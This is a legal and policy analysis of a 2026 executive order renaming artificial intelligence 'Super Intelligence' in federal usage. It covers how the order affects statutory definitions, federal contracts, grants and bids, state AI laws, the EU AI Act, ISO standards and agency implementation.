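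If the office collects the reports only for its own planning, it is free to ask for fewer of them, so the narrower wording takes effect even though the change was accidental. If a statute requires the office to collect them, the duty keeps its old scope. Guidance under the Advancing American AI Act likewise cannot narrow the duty Congress gave agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses, as defined in section 238(g). An agency that omitted a system from its inventory because the system did not count as SI would violate the Act, even if its staff were following the agency's manual.

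### The Gulf of America

Trump had changed official names before, and in January 2025 he could rely on a 1947 federal law on place names, under which the Board on Geographic Names chooses names for official use, subject to the approval of the Secretary of the Interior. In Executive Order 14172, signed on his first day back in office, Trump cited this law and told the Secretary to rename the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America within 30 days. The Interior Department announced the change four days later. In Jackson's terms, Trump was acting with Congress's authorisation.

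Even so, the order did not change the name in statutes. For example, it did not retitle the Gulf of Mexico Energy Security Act of 2006, under which four coastal states share revenue from offshore oil and gas. The states' shares depend on the areas that Congress described, regardless of the Gulf's name on maps.

The renaming could also change what a document covers. Under the order, the new name applies only to the American part of the continental shelf, up to the boundaries with Mexico and Cuba. A government scientist who replaces "Gulf of Mexico" with the new name in a report on currents across the whole basin would, strictly speaking, be describing a smaller area. Dropping section 238(g) from the budget instruction is the same mistake, because in both cases the writer changes a name and also changes the definition.

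### The Department of War

The renaming of the Department of Defense is a closer comparison because no statute let Trump choose that name. His order, which the White House's *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025) gives in full, calls the new name an "additional secondary title". Other agencies must accommodate it, as long as it does not cause confusion about "legal, statutory, or international obligations". *Military.com*'s *The Department of War?* (2025) compares the result to a company that trades under one name while its contracts and tax records stay under another. That comparison suits a department, which signs contracts and appears in court, but works less well for SI, which names a category. A mistake about SI can change which systems a rule covers, rather than just leaving a reader unsure who is acting.

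Supporters and opponents of the department's new name both accept the legal position. A House Republican Policy Committee memo supporting the name describes "secondary titles" and repeats the condition about confusion. David Crane, a former international prosecutor who opposes the change, titled his Jurist commentary *Only Congress Can Rename a Cabinet Department. The Senate Should Say No* (2026). In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to write the name into law, which would require almost 7,600 changes to federal statutes, according to The Washington Times (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Asks US Congress for Name Change to 'Department of War'* (2026) reported scepticism in both parties. In July the House passed a defence bill containing a version of the change by 216 votes to 212, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law*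 (2026), but in late October the department's spokesman was still urging Congress to put the name into law.

In the Newsweek report *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) compares the switch to SI with the adoption of the name "Department of War" and links to an earlier Newsweek article about a "legal blow" to that name. The blow was most likely a memorandum from the department's inspector general, not a court ruling. In *Guidance for use of Department of War Secondary Titles*, dated 1 April 2026, assistant inspector general Bern (2026) told the inspector general's staff when to use the new name and when to avoid it.

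Most of the memorandum adopts the new name. From 6 April, staff had to use it in reports, letters to Congress and email signatures. But Bern barred the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, which investigates fraud against the department, from using the name at all, and barred everyone in the office from using it in subpoenas, court filings or agreements with organisations outside the department. These instructions bind only the inspector general's own staff, and they do not declare the President's order unlawful.

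Defense One's *Pentagon investigators blocked from using 'War Department' in official documents* (2026) suggests that the inspector general was worried about losing criminal cases. An unnamed contractor stated this worry most clearly, telling the outlet that "even minor deviations from statutory identity" could undermine a prosecution. Bern's reasons are milder and include keeping costs down and avoiding legal confusion. The contractor probably overstates the danger, since federal courts disregard errors that do not affect a defendant's substantial rights, and a wrong name on a document would rarely do so. But a defence lawyer could still use the error to cause delay, which investigators can easily avoid by using the statutory name.

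Bern also required a standard footnote in reports and outside correspondence, explaining that the secondary titles do not affect the inspector general's "primary statutory title or authorities". The footnote also appears on the DoD Office of Inspector General's web page *About the DoW Office of Inspector General*. The contractor told Defense One that the repeated disclaimers and footnotes show how hard officials are trying to contain the risk of the rebranding. Agencies could easily add a similar footnote to documents about SI, naming the statutory definition that applies. In court, a government lawyer who relies on 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) would do best to follow the investigators' practice and write "artificial intelligence", as Congress did.

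## Federal contracts, grants and bids

### Contracts and grants already in force

The order exempts contracts that agencies signed before 29 September 2026, so an earlier contract for "artificial intelligence" keeps those words. Trump took a different approach in *Preventing Woke AI*, his July 2025 order on political bias in large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots). He told agencies to "revise existing contracts for LLMs" by adding new terms, but only where this was practicable and consistent with the contracts.

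He needed that last condition because a contract binds the government much as it binds a private company. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), the Supreme Court held that even Congress could not cancel the government's life insurance contracts with First World War soldiers just to save money. An executive order ranks below a statute, so it cannot change a software company's contract either.

The terms can still change in the ways the contract allows. Agencies buy most software on commercial terms. The standard clause for these purchases in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook, permits changes "only by written agreement of the parties". In some other contracts, the contracting officer, who signs for the government, can change the work without the company's consent, for example by altering the description of services. The company can then claim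 more money if its costs rise. But a duty to disclose AI is not a description of services, so an agency would normally need the company's signature to reword it even in those contracts.

In practice, contractors may have little choice about agreeing to new terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts from which other agencies order goods and services. GSA updates these contracts together in "refreshes", and a company that rejects the new terms risks losing its place. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) points out that GSA proposed adding an AI clause this way in March 2026, instead of through the usual rulemaking procedure. GSA could add "Super Intelligence" to thousands of existing contracts the same way.

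Agencies have more control over grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, usually pays a multiyear grant in yearly awards. It attaches its current terms to each award, and a university accepts them by drawing the money. A grant that began in 2025 could therefore carry the new term in its 2027 award, while the 2025 award keeps its original terms.

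### Purchasing rules in 2025 and 2026

The main rules on buying AI are in OMB's memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025. They apply to contracts from solicitations (published invitations to bid) issued since the start of October 2025, and to older contracts that agencies extend after that date. Agencies must stop vendors from training commercial AI on non-public government data without consent, and should consider making vendors disclose their use of AI. In December 2025 OMB added memorandum M-26-04, which carries out the order on political bias in LLMs. OMB does not appear to have reissued either memorandum with the new term by early December 2026, and it does not have to, since the renaming applies to new documents.

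GSA's AI clause is a better test because GSA was finishing it when Trump signed the order. Under GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contracting officers "must insert" the clause in solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities. The draft took its definition of an AI system from the Advancing American AI Act, the 2022 statute that relies on section 238(g), rather than from Title 15. It also defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* traces that term to M-25-22's preference for domestic AI.

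The draft clause would have required contractors to identify any AI system they used to perform a contract, and GSA could have added it to existing Schedule contracts as well as new ones, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The industry objected, and on 17 June GSA published a narrower version. Its new title is "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems (LLMs)" (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

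According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the revised clause covered only GSA contracts in which an LLM would process government data, but it described those contractors' duties in much more detail. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions by GSA, including protection for trade secrets, a cap on what a contractor could owe for removing a rejected system, and written notice with a chance to fix a breach before GSA ended the contract for cause.

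GSA issued the final clause by 1 October, within two days of the renaming order. It used a "deviation", an authorised departure from the standard purchasing rules, which let it include the clause in new contracts before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Robles (2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*) gives 19 October as the effective date and notes that GSA had made some of the changes industry groups wanted. People who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

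GSA probably kept the term "AI". Will and Robles both call it an AI clause. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a Wiley Rein client alert, also uses the term, even though the firm had just advised its clients about the renaming. This evidence is fairly weak because journalists and lawyers can use the old term regardless of what GSA wrote. However, the order seems to require "SI" in the upcoming formal rule, unless a statute prevents it. GSA could comply by changing the label and keeping the reference to the 2022 Act.

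### How courts would read "Super Intelligence" in a contract

Wiley Rein expects agencies to start using "SI" in solicitations and other procurement documents. This seems right, because a solicitation issued after the order is a new non-statutory document and no exemption covers it. The change matters more in a solicitation than on a website, because a solicitation's clauses normally become part of the contract.

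A clause that defines SI as artificial intelligence under 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) is the easiest case, because the parties have agreed on the statutory definition and the label does not matter. They should also agree on which date's version applies, because Congress may change the definition. A court would normally apply the version in force when they signed, unless they wrote "as amended". A clause that defines SI "as in Executive Order 14434" is riskier. The order's definition holds only until a president or Congress acts otherwise, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Executive Order, Industry Accord*. The parties could later disagree about whether a new federal definition applies to their contract.

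If the clause gives no definition, the order does not automatically supply one. In *Northrop Grumman Information Technology v. United States* (2008), the federal appeals court that hears most contract disputes with the government required clear language before it would treat an outside document as part of a contract. The order would still be strong evidence of what both sides meant by the new capitalised term. Federal officials began using the term in September 2026 on the President's instructions, so the most natural reading is the meaning he gave it.

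The company could reply that it understood the term in its technical sense, superintelligence. Courts consider evidence of trade usage. In *Metric Constructors v. NASA* (1999), a builder had agreed to install "new lamps" shortly before finishing a NASA building. NASA wanted every lamp replaced, but the same appeals court accepted evidence that builders understood such wording to cover only burnt-out or broken lamps. The argument is weaker for SI because government contractors have their own trade usage, which has included the government's term since the order.

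If a court still found the clause unclear, it might apply the rule that unclear terms are interpreted against the party that wrote them. The Supreme Court applied this rule against the government in *United States v. Seckinger* (1970), when it refused to read a vague clause as making a contractor pay for the government's own negligence. But under *Beacon Construction v. United States* (1963), a company cannot rely on the rule if it failed to ask about an obvious omission or inconsistency before bidding. The lack of a definition for "Super Intelligence" is arguably an obvious omission, so a careful bidder would ask about it in writing while the agency is still taking questions.

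The order exempts earlier technical documents, which makes inconsistent terminology quite likely. For example, an agency can attach a 2024 specification that uses "AI" to a 2027 solicitation that uses "SI". The documents don't conflict on this point if both terms have the same scope. A court would try to read the documents together before choosing between them.

Real conflicts are possible, however. Suppose a clause forbids the contractor to use SI to assess benefit claims, while the specification requires an "AI tool" that ranks the same claims by urgency. The FAR's standard clauses settle such conflicts by ranking the parts of a contract. In commercial purchases and most other negotiated contracts, the specification comes last, so the prohibition would prevail. Before building anything, the contractor should ask the agency to correct the specification.

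The parties can also agree which contract terms prevail over others. GSA's March draft clause would have prevailed over any other contract terms related to AI, including a seller's commercial licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). If a later clause of this kind prevailed over all terms "related to SI", a software company might argue that its licence was unaffected because it mentions only AI. The argument would probably fail, but a short definition in the clause would prevent it.

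### A 2025 contract that the parties extend in 2027

In a hypothetical example, the Department of Agriculture hires a company in May 2025 to run the software farmers use to apply for loans. The two-year contract is on commercial terms and requires the company to disclose any "artificial intelligence, as defined in section 238(g)" within ten days of starting to use it for the work. The company discloses a chatbot that answers farmers' questions and an image generator that illustrates the help pages.

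Executive Order 14434 does not change anything in this contract. If the company starts using a second chatbot in November 2026, it must disclose that use within ten days.

In May 2027 the department wants to extend the contract for two more years. If the contract includes an option to extend, the department can use it without the company's consent, but only on the terms already agreed. In *New England Tank Industries v. United States* (1988), the appeals court required the government to follow an option's terms exactly. The department therefore cannot use the option to impose a new disclosure clause and would need a modification signed by both sides to add one. It has a reason to redraft anyway, because M-25-22 applies to the extension.

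The effect on disclosure then depends on how the department words the modification:

- **It replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and keeps the reference to section 238(g).** The duty stays the same, and the company must disclose any new chatbot or image generator.
- **It also replaces the reference with 15 U.S.C. 9401(3).** Chatbots are still covered, but the company could argue that a new image generator is not.
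- **It deletes the definition and adds no other.** The company could argue that SI means superintelligence and that it has nothing to disclose. It would probably lose, because the order explains the new term and the company disclosed ordinary systems for two years under the old clause.
- **It leaves the old clause alone and adds a sentence requiring disclosure of "Super Intelligence" before use.** The contract then has two duties with different deadlines.

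The last version would cause the most trouble. If the company started using another chatbot on 1 June 2027 and disclosed it on 8 June, it would meet the ten-day deadline. But if SI includes chatbots, it would break the new duty to disclose before use. The company would argue that the new sentence must cover something different, since courts try to give every part of a contract some effect. It would say the department wanted early warning only of exceptionally powerful systems.

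This argument is respectable, and would also be if a regulation used both terms. The department could answer that even if the terms mean the same thing, the new sentence has an effect because it brings the deadline forward. It could also say that it used the new word because of the order. The department would probably win, but it could have avoided the dispute by amending the old clause.

A hurried drafter might also borrow the term "AI system" from M-25-22. That memo's definition excludes common commercial products, so a clause using it would no longer require the company to disclose an AI feature in its word processor.

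### Bids and applications that say "AI"

The purchasing statutes give companies fairly good protection against an official disregarding a bid because it offers "AI", as a company might reasonably fear when the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term. Congress requires agencies to award contracts "based solely on the factors specified in the solicitation", so an agency would break that rule if it marked down a bid for its vocabulary without having said it would. The losing company could protest to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

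Even if an agency told bidders in a solicitation to write "SI", using the old term would usually be a minor mistake. For sealed bids, the FAR requires contracting officers to waive defects that are "merely a matter of form and not of substance", or to let the bidder correct them. An agency could be stricter in a negotiated purchase, where it can set and enforce format rules, but rejecting an otherwise good proposal over one synonym would still be hard to defend.

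Companies face a greater risk when they answer questions on bid forms. If a form asks whether a bidder will use Super Intelligence, a bidder with an ordinary chatbot may read the term in its technical sense and tick "no". That answer would probably be false under the government's definition, and the company could lose the contract. A bidder can avoid this by reading the term as artificial intelligence, as defined in Title 15, and stating that it has done so.

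Grant applicants are in a similar position. Federal grant rules require agencies to describe their review criteria in the funding notice and assess competitive applications on merit, but no agency appears to have said publicly how it will treat an application that uses the term "AI". The closest statement is NIH's 23 October notice, *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It quotes the Title 15 definition in full as NIH's interpretation of SI, changing only "artificial" to "[Super]" in the second sentence.

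The notice does not tell applicants to use the new term, and it mentions no penalty for using the old one. This suggests that the instruction applies only to NIH's own writing. The notice also lists no related announcements, although NIH has had a policy since September 2025 of refusing to consider applications that AI has substantially developed. That policy still uses the term "AI", but it would apply to an application written mostly by a chatbot even if the researcher called the chatbot "SI".

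Before planning a purchase, agencies also publish requests for information, asking companies what they could supply. A reply is not an offer, so a company that writes "AI" in one does not give up any legal right. Officials can ignore a reply whether or not it uses that term.

### Whether the change is more than cosmetic

Stanciuc describes the change as cosmetic: "Same technology, same legal definition, but two new letters." That is fair for most contractors. A company with a signed contract does not need to do anything, and a company bidding for a new one can usually treat SI as another name for AI. The NIH notice supports this reading, since NIH gave the new term the old definition and left its other policies unchanged.

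Wiley Rein is more cautious and warns of "other ramifications" if federal terms diverge from those in industry standards and companies' compliance programmes. In contracts, the risk comes mostly from combining old and new texts. A main contractor may sign an SI clause in 2027 while its subcontractors still work under 2025 agreements that say "AI". If the clause uses the Title 15 definition and the agreements use the one in section 238(g), the subcontractors may report systems that the main contractor does not need to disclose. It would be worse if a subcontractor read "SI" as superintelligence and reported nothing, because the main contractor might then breach its own duty to disclose without knowing it.

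The False Claims Act can expose a company to more than an ordinary contract claim. A company that knowingly bills the government while hiding a breach that matters to payment can owe three times the government's loss. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that "knowingly" depends on what the company actually believed, not on whether someone could reasonably have read the rule differently. A company whose emails show that it understood SI to include its chatbot could not later rely on the technical meaning. An honest misunderstanding would be a defence to the fraud claim, but the company might still have broken the contract.

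The cosmetic reading is therefore right about the order itself but understates the risk in the contracts that agencies will write under it. The risk in any single contract is small and easy to remove. But agencies will amend a very large number of contracts over the next few years, and some officials will search for "AI" and replace it without checking the context.

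## States, companies and standards bodies that still say AI

Trump addressed the order to the executive branch, so everyone else may keep writing "AI". A company that never deals with the federal government may never have to write "Super Intelligence". Giella reported that Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy", but the insult has no legal effect.

The president could hardly have extended the order to states and private companies. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that local police chiefs run background checks on gun buyers, because the federal government may not command state officers to carry out a federal programme. A law telling state officials which words to use would very likely fail for the same reason, even if Congress enacted it. The First Amendment generally stops the government from prescribing what private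 companies say, so they encounter the new term mainly in federal forms, contracts and guidance.

### California's order

Governor Gavin Newsom of California responded the next day, 30 September 2026, by signing Executive Order N-10-26. In it, he told state agencies and departments under his authority to keep writing "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". The order took effect immediately and makes an exception where the old term would be inconsistent with the law, according to the Mexican news report *Gavin Newsom desafía a Trump* (Carrasco, 2026).

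Newsom's stated reasons are that California dominates AI innovation and that no other state has done more to protect consumers from the technology's dangers. He gave nearly the same reasons earlier that month in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), where he counted 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies as Californian. These reasons explain why he thinks California should lead on AI policy but have little to do with the name. Carrasco also attributes a more relevant argument to him, that renaming AI neither reduces its risks nor improves its regulation, which is true but applies equally to keeping the old name.

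Newsom's order has almost no effect beyond naming. His office announced it in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), under the line "Signs executive order declaring the obvious". The office exaggerated in describing the order there as one "to actually define *artificial intelligence*" and as permanent. The operative clause chooses a name and leaves the definition to other texts, and California's legislature had already adopted a common definition of AI for several state codes in 2024. A later governor can revoke the order, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027.

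It also covers only part of the state's government, because Californians elect their attorney general separately and the governor cannot give orders to the legislature or the courts. Companies may call their products whatever they like.

The exception could matter when a state agency deals with the federal government. Suppose California's agriculture department applies for a federal grant on a form that asks about "Super Intelligence". If a federal regulation required applicants to use that term, the exception would let the department use it. Otherwise, the department could write "AI (SI on the federal form)", which would satisfy Newsom's order and still answer the question.

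Other Californian measures affect companies far more. In March 2026 Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26, on how the state buys and uses generative AI. Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI* explains that the order is not enforceable by itself but directs agencies to take steps that will bind companies. The naming order, N-10-26, gives employers no new duties, but bills that Newsom signed the same day do. They forbid employers to rely only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone, and require them to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff.

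### Definitions in state law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes developers of the most capable models publish safety information and report serious incidents. Legislators set its scope with a series of definitions, each narrower than the one before:

- An "artificial intelligence model" is an engineered or machine-based system, with some level of autonomy, that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". It does so for explicit or implicit objectives, and its outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.
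- A "foundation model" is an AI model that its developer trained on broad data and designed for general use, and that people can adapt to many different tasks.
- A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and whose annual revenue, including their affiliates', exceeds $500 million.

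New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 had a definition of artificial intelligence that closely followed the Title 15 wording. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the Act much closer to SB 53, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and the same $500 million revenue test for the main duties. Illinois's SB 315 also regulates large frontier developers and takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

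A federal change of name does not change these state definitions, because only the legislatures that enacted them can amend them. A developer that used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model has the same duties in California whether federal officials call the model AI or SI. New York's first version would also have been unaffected, because copying a federal definition into a state statute does not tie the copy to later changes in the original.

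Federal statutes can override state law, as can an agency's regulations if Congress has given the agency that power, but a president's choice of words cannot. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*, a report on Trump's separate December 2025 order against state AI laws, says "only Congress has the authority to override state laws". That is slightly too strong, given such regulations, but it is right about an executive order with no statute behind it. In Order 14434, Trump did not try to displace any state law.

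Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer may then follow that document instead. If a federal agency published such standards for "SI incidents", the state office would have to check which systems and incidents they cover, because the label alone would not show whether the standards qualify.

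### The EU and international standards

The European Union's AI Act defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Only EU institutions can amend the Act. It applies to American companies that put AI systems on the European market, and they may need this definition more often than the federal one.

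The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, jointly publish the main international AI standards. ISO/IEC 22989 sets out the vocabulary and defines an AI system as an "engineered system" that generates outputs for human-defined objectives. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, uses that vocabulary, and companies can hire auditors to certify that they meet it. National standards organisations vote on changes to these standards. The American member of ISO is a private non-profit, so Trump's order does not bind it.

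The definitions differ in ways that matter for some systems:

| Text | Term defined | Objectives | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which also sets the scope of SI | Artificial intelligence | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations or decisions |
| SB 53 | Artificial intelligence model | Explicit or implicit | Any that can influence an environment |
| EU AI Act | AI system | Explicit or implicit | Predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, among others |
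| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI system | Human-defined | Content, forecasts, recommendations and decisions, among others |

An image generator, which is only arguably SI, clearly meets the other three definitions. A tax program that applies a typed-in table of rates probably falls outside the Title 15 definition. The EU's legislators explained in the Act's preamble that they did not mean to cover systems that only follow rules written by people. The ISO/IEC definition has no such limit and probably covers the program.

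### Two vocabularies in compliance work

Dickey, a privacy and AI lawyer, expects organisations to see "SI" in federal material while state laws, vendor questionnaires and their own policies still use "AI". Dickey does not think a company has to replace every "AI". The harder job is keeping track of two terms that may cover the same systems in one document and slightly different ones in another. Wiley Rein's warning about diverging terms also covers state laws and corporate governance frameworks.

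Many companies use software that alerts them to new rules containing chosen keywords. Giella reported that the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force recently issued guidance on corporate compliance. A company that searches only for "artificial intelligence" could miss the next federal notice of that kind.

Renaming a document can also create uncertainty about laws that cite it by title. Under a Texas AI law in force since January 2026, a company accused of a violation has a defence if it discovers the violation through its own review and substantially complies with the generative AI profile of the federal standards agency's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. If the agency reissued the profile with "Super Intelligence" in its title, the name would no longer match the statute. The company's lawyers would have to argue that the defence still applied, but they would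 probably succeed because the law refers to the "most recent version" and also accepts other recognised frameworks.

Questionnaires are harder to control because people copy them. A bank might take a question about "SI systems" from federal guidance and send it to every supplier. A supplier in Munich that has never heard of the order could read "SI" as "superintelligence" and answer "none", although it uses machine learning in all its products. The bank's records would then be wrong, even though neither company had acted in bad faith.

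### A mapping clause

A company can deal with most of this by adding a mapping clause to its AI policy, a short passage that states how staff should read each term. Take a hypothetical company in Oakland that makes hospital software, sells it in California and Germany, and takes part in a federal research project. It has three products: a program that learned to predict missed appointments, an image generator for patient leaflets, and a billing tool that applies rates typed in by staff. Its clause could read:

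> In this policy, "AI" means an AI system under ISO/IEC 22989. "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in a US federal document means artificial intelligence under 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), in the version in force on the document's date, unless the document gives another definition. If a law or contract defines a term, that definition applies to the duties the law or contract creates. "SI" does not mean superintelligence unless the document clearly uses it that way.

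The company then adds a column for each definition to its list of systems. The appointment program is AI under ISO/IEC 22989 and the EU Act, and it is also SI. The image generator is AI under both ISO/IEC 22989 and the EU Act, and arguably SI. The billing tool is probably AI only under ISO/IEC 22989. None of the three is a frontier model. If the company is asked to list its SI systems for the federal project, it can report the appointment program and add the image generator with a note explaining the doubt.

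The shorter sentence "AI and SI mean the same thing" would cause mistakes. If staff used the federal definition for both terms, they might drop the image generator from their European records, although the EU Act imposes transparency duties on systems that generate images. That mistake could lead to a fine. Using the ISO/IEC definition for both might lead staff to report the billing tool to a federal agency as SI. This would usually just make a form longer, though the answer to the government would still be inaccurate.

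The clause guides only the company's own staff, and a regulator or court would still apply the statute. Someone also has to reread the clause when a definition changes, and the order's own definition is temporary.

### How much trouble a synonym causes

There is a good case that having two names for AI is a minor nuisance, because a synonym with a fixed definition does not change anyone's duties. The EU manages with many more names, since its AI Act exists in 24 official languages, all equally authoritative. A German company writes "KI" and a French one writes "IA", and people understand that both mean the same technology.

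"AI" was never a precise term either. Before September 2026, when the ISO/IEC, European and federal definitions all used it, the company in Oakland would still have needed a separate column for each. "SI" is arguably clearer in a federal document, because it has one definition unless the author gives another, while "AI" could refer to the definition in Title 15 or the one in section 238(g).

The comparison with translation is imperfect because German speakers did not already use "KI" for something else, whereas people in the technology industry did already use "superintelligence". The capital letter and space that distinguish "Super Intelligence" are easy to overlook. The mapping clause is mostly for people like the sales manager filling in a customer's questionnaire, who, unlike a lawyer, may not look up the definition. A company with no federal business can probably do without the clause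 for now and just add "Super Intelligence" to its search alerts.

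## How agencies have carried the order out

By 6 December 2026 most federal agencies had started using "Super Intelligence". Giella found officials "mostly compliant", although several departments still mix "SI" and "AI", sometimes on the same page. Trump set no date for the switch, so agencies have moved at very different speeds.

*The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026), a web page that tracks the wording of government sites, concludes that because the order gives no date for the change, a page that still says AI "has broken nothing". This is fair for pages written before the order, since officials need time to find and edit them, but too generous for new documents. A press release written in November has no old text to update, and the instruction to write "SI" in new documents applied from the day Trump signed the order.

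### The first weeks

One part of the State Department switched to "super intelligence" a week before the order was issued. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would "officially" rename AI because the existing name makes the technology seem "fake". *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (Lee, 2026) reported that Michael Drager emailed his staff the same day, telling them to change every reference in their documents and positions. Drager is a senior official in the bureau that oversees American missions to the UN and other international bodies. He did not need an executive order, because a manager can set the house style for a bureau's own papers.

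The rest of the department followed in October. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that covers emails, speeches, websites and official titles. The cable preserves legal language and historical records, much as the order does.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had posted a notice by 2 October, three days after Trump signed the order. Wiley Rein's alert, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, quotes its statement that NIST "is working to update its communications to incorporate the term". NASA later put almost the same sentence on its website, so the agencies probably shared a template or one copied the other. The wording is a little weaker than the order, because an agency could "incorporate" the new term and still keep the old one, which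 Trump told agencies to replace.

The White House was slower to change its own site. On 2 October its menu still read "Lead the World in AI", and AI.gov, the administration's site on the technology, used "AI" 45 times and never used the new term. When Inside the Suits checked again on 29 October, the menu read "Lead the World in SI". AI.gov was now titled "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI" anywhere, although the White House menu still had one "AI.Gov" link.

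White House staff used the new term in new documents immediately. In the fact sheet that accompanied the order, they also applied it to earlier policies, which the order did not call for. The fact sheet refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the government adopted the term, and to the Biden administration's "SI policies", but keeps the original title of "America's AI Action Plan". A reader who searches for the March framework under its new name may not find the original.

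### NASA

*'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's response to the order, using internal NASA documents and recordings of meetings. By 16 October, less than three weeks after the order, NASA was changing its digital systems as well as its communications. The administrator in the title is Jared Isaacman. Employees had concerns about the changes, while top officials pushed to speed them up.

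The order has no deadline, so it doesn't explain that hurry. It also mentions websites but not other digital systems. Labels that the public sees are simple enough to change, but names inside software are riskier. If someone renames a database column called "ai_projects" without updating a program that reads it, the program stops working. NASA could reasonably leave such names alone, at least where they appear in existing technical documents, which the order exempts.

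Friesen's explanatory page for NASA originally used the looser section 238(g) definition, by way of Executive Order 13960. NASA updated the page on 6 November. Changing only the name on a page like this gives the new term the wrong scope.

### The Pentagon's AI office

On 13 November the Department of Defense renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the office also got a logo, new social media accounts and a new web address, SI.mil. Its existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships continue.

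When the department replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the office's name, it also dropped "Chief Digital", although the office still supports a data platform. The department could rename the office without Congress because it had created the office itself, but statutes that mention the "Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer" keep that title.

Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. The order gives the Pentagon no reason to publish less about the office. After the redesign of the office's website, however, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts want the Pentagon to publish more about it, as it did under the old name.

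### Pages that use both terms

Giella found mixed wording at three departments. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the global AI supply chain, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. Someone has clearly edited the page since September. The remaining uses of "AI" can stay if they quote older agreements, but they should change under both the order and the October cable if they are the department's own description.

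The Energy Department announced research awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence" under its Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to science. Half of the 12 Office of Science projects it announced still have "AI" in their names. One is AI-extended Interfacial Separations, or AXIS, whose acronym would no longer work if "SI" replaced "AI". The department can probably print such names, because they identify the projects. Only the broadest reading of "will not acknowledge" would forbid it.

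Giella puts the Department of Health and Human Services in the same group. An agency can use both terms without disobeying the order. For example, the National Institutes of Health, part of the department, adopts "SI" in its October 2026 notice but keeps "AI" in its 2025 policy on grant applications, as the order allows.

### The Justice Department's guidance

On 3 December the Justice Department published guidance on how prosecutors will assess the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use SI. These programmes are the internal controls that companies use to prevent and detect crime. Giella attributes the guidance to a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, but seems to confuse two bodies with similar names.

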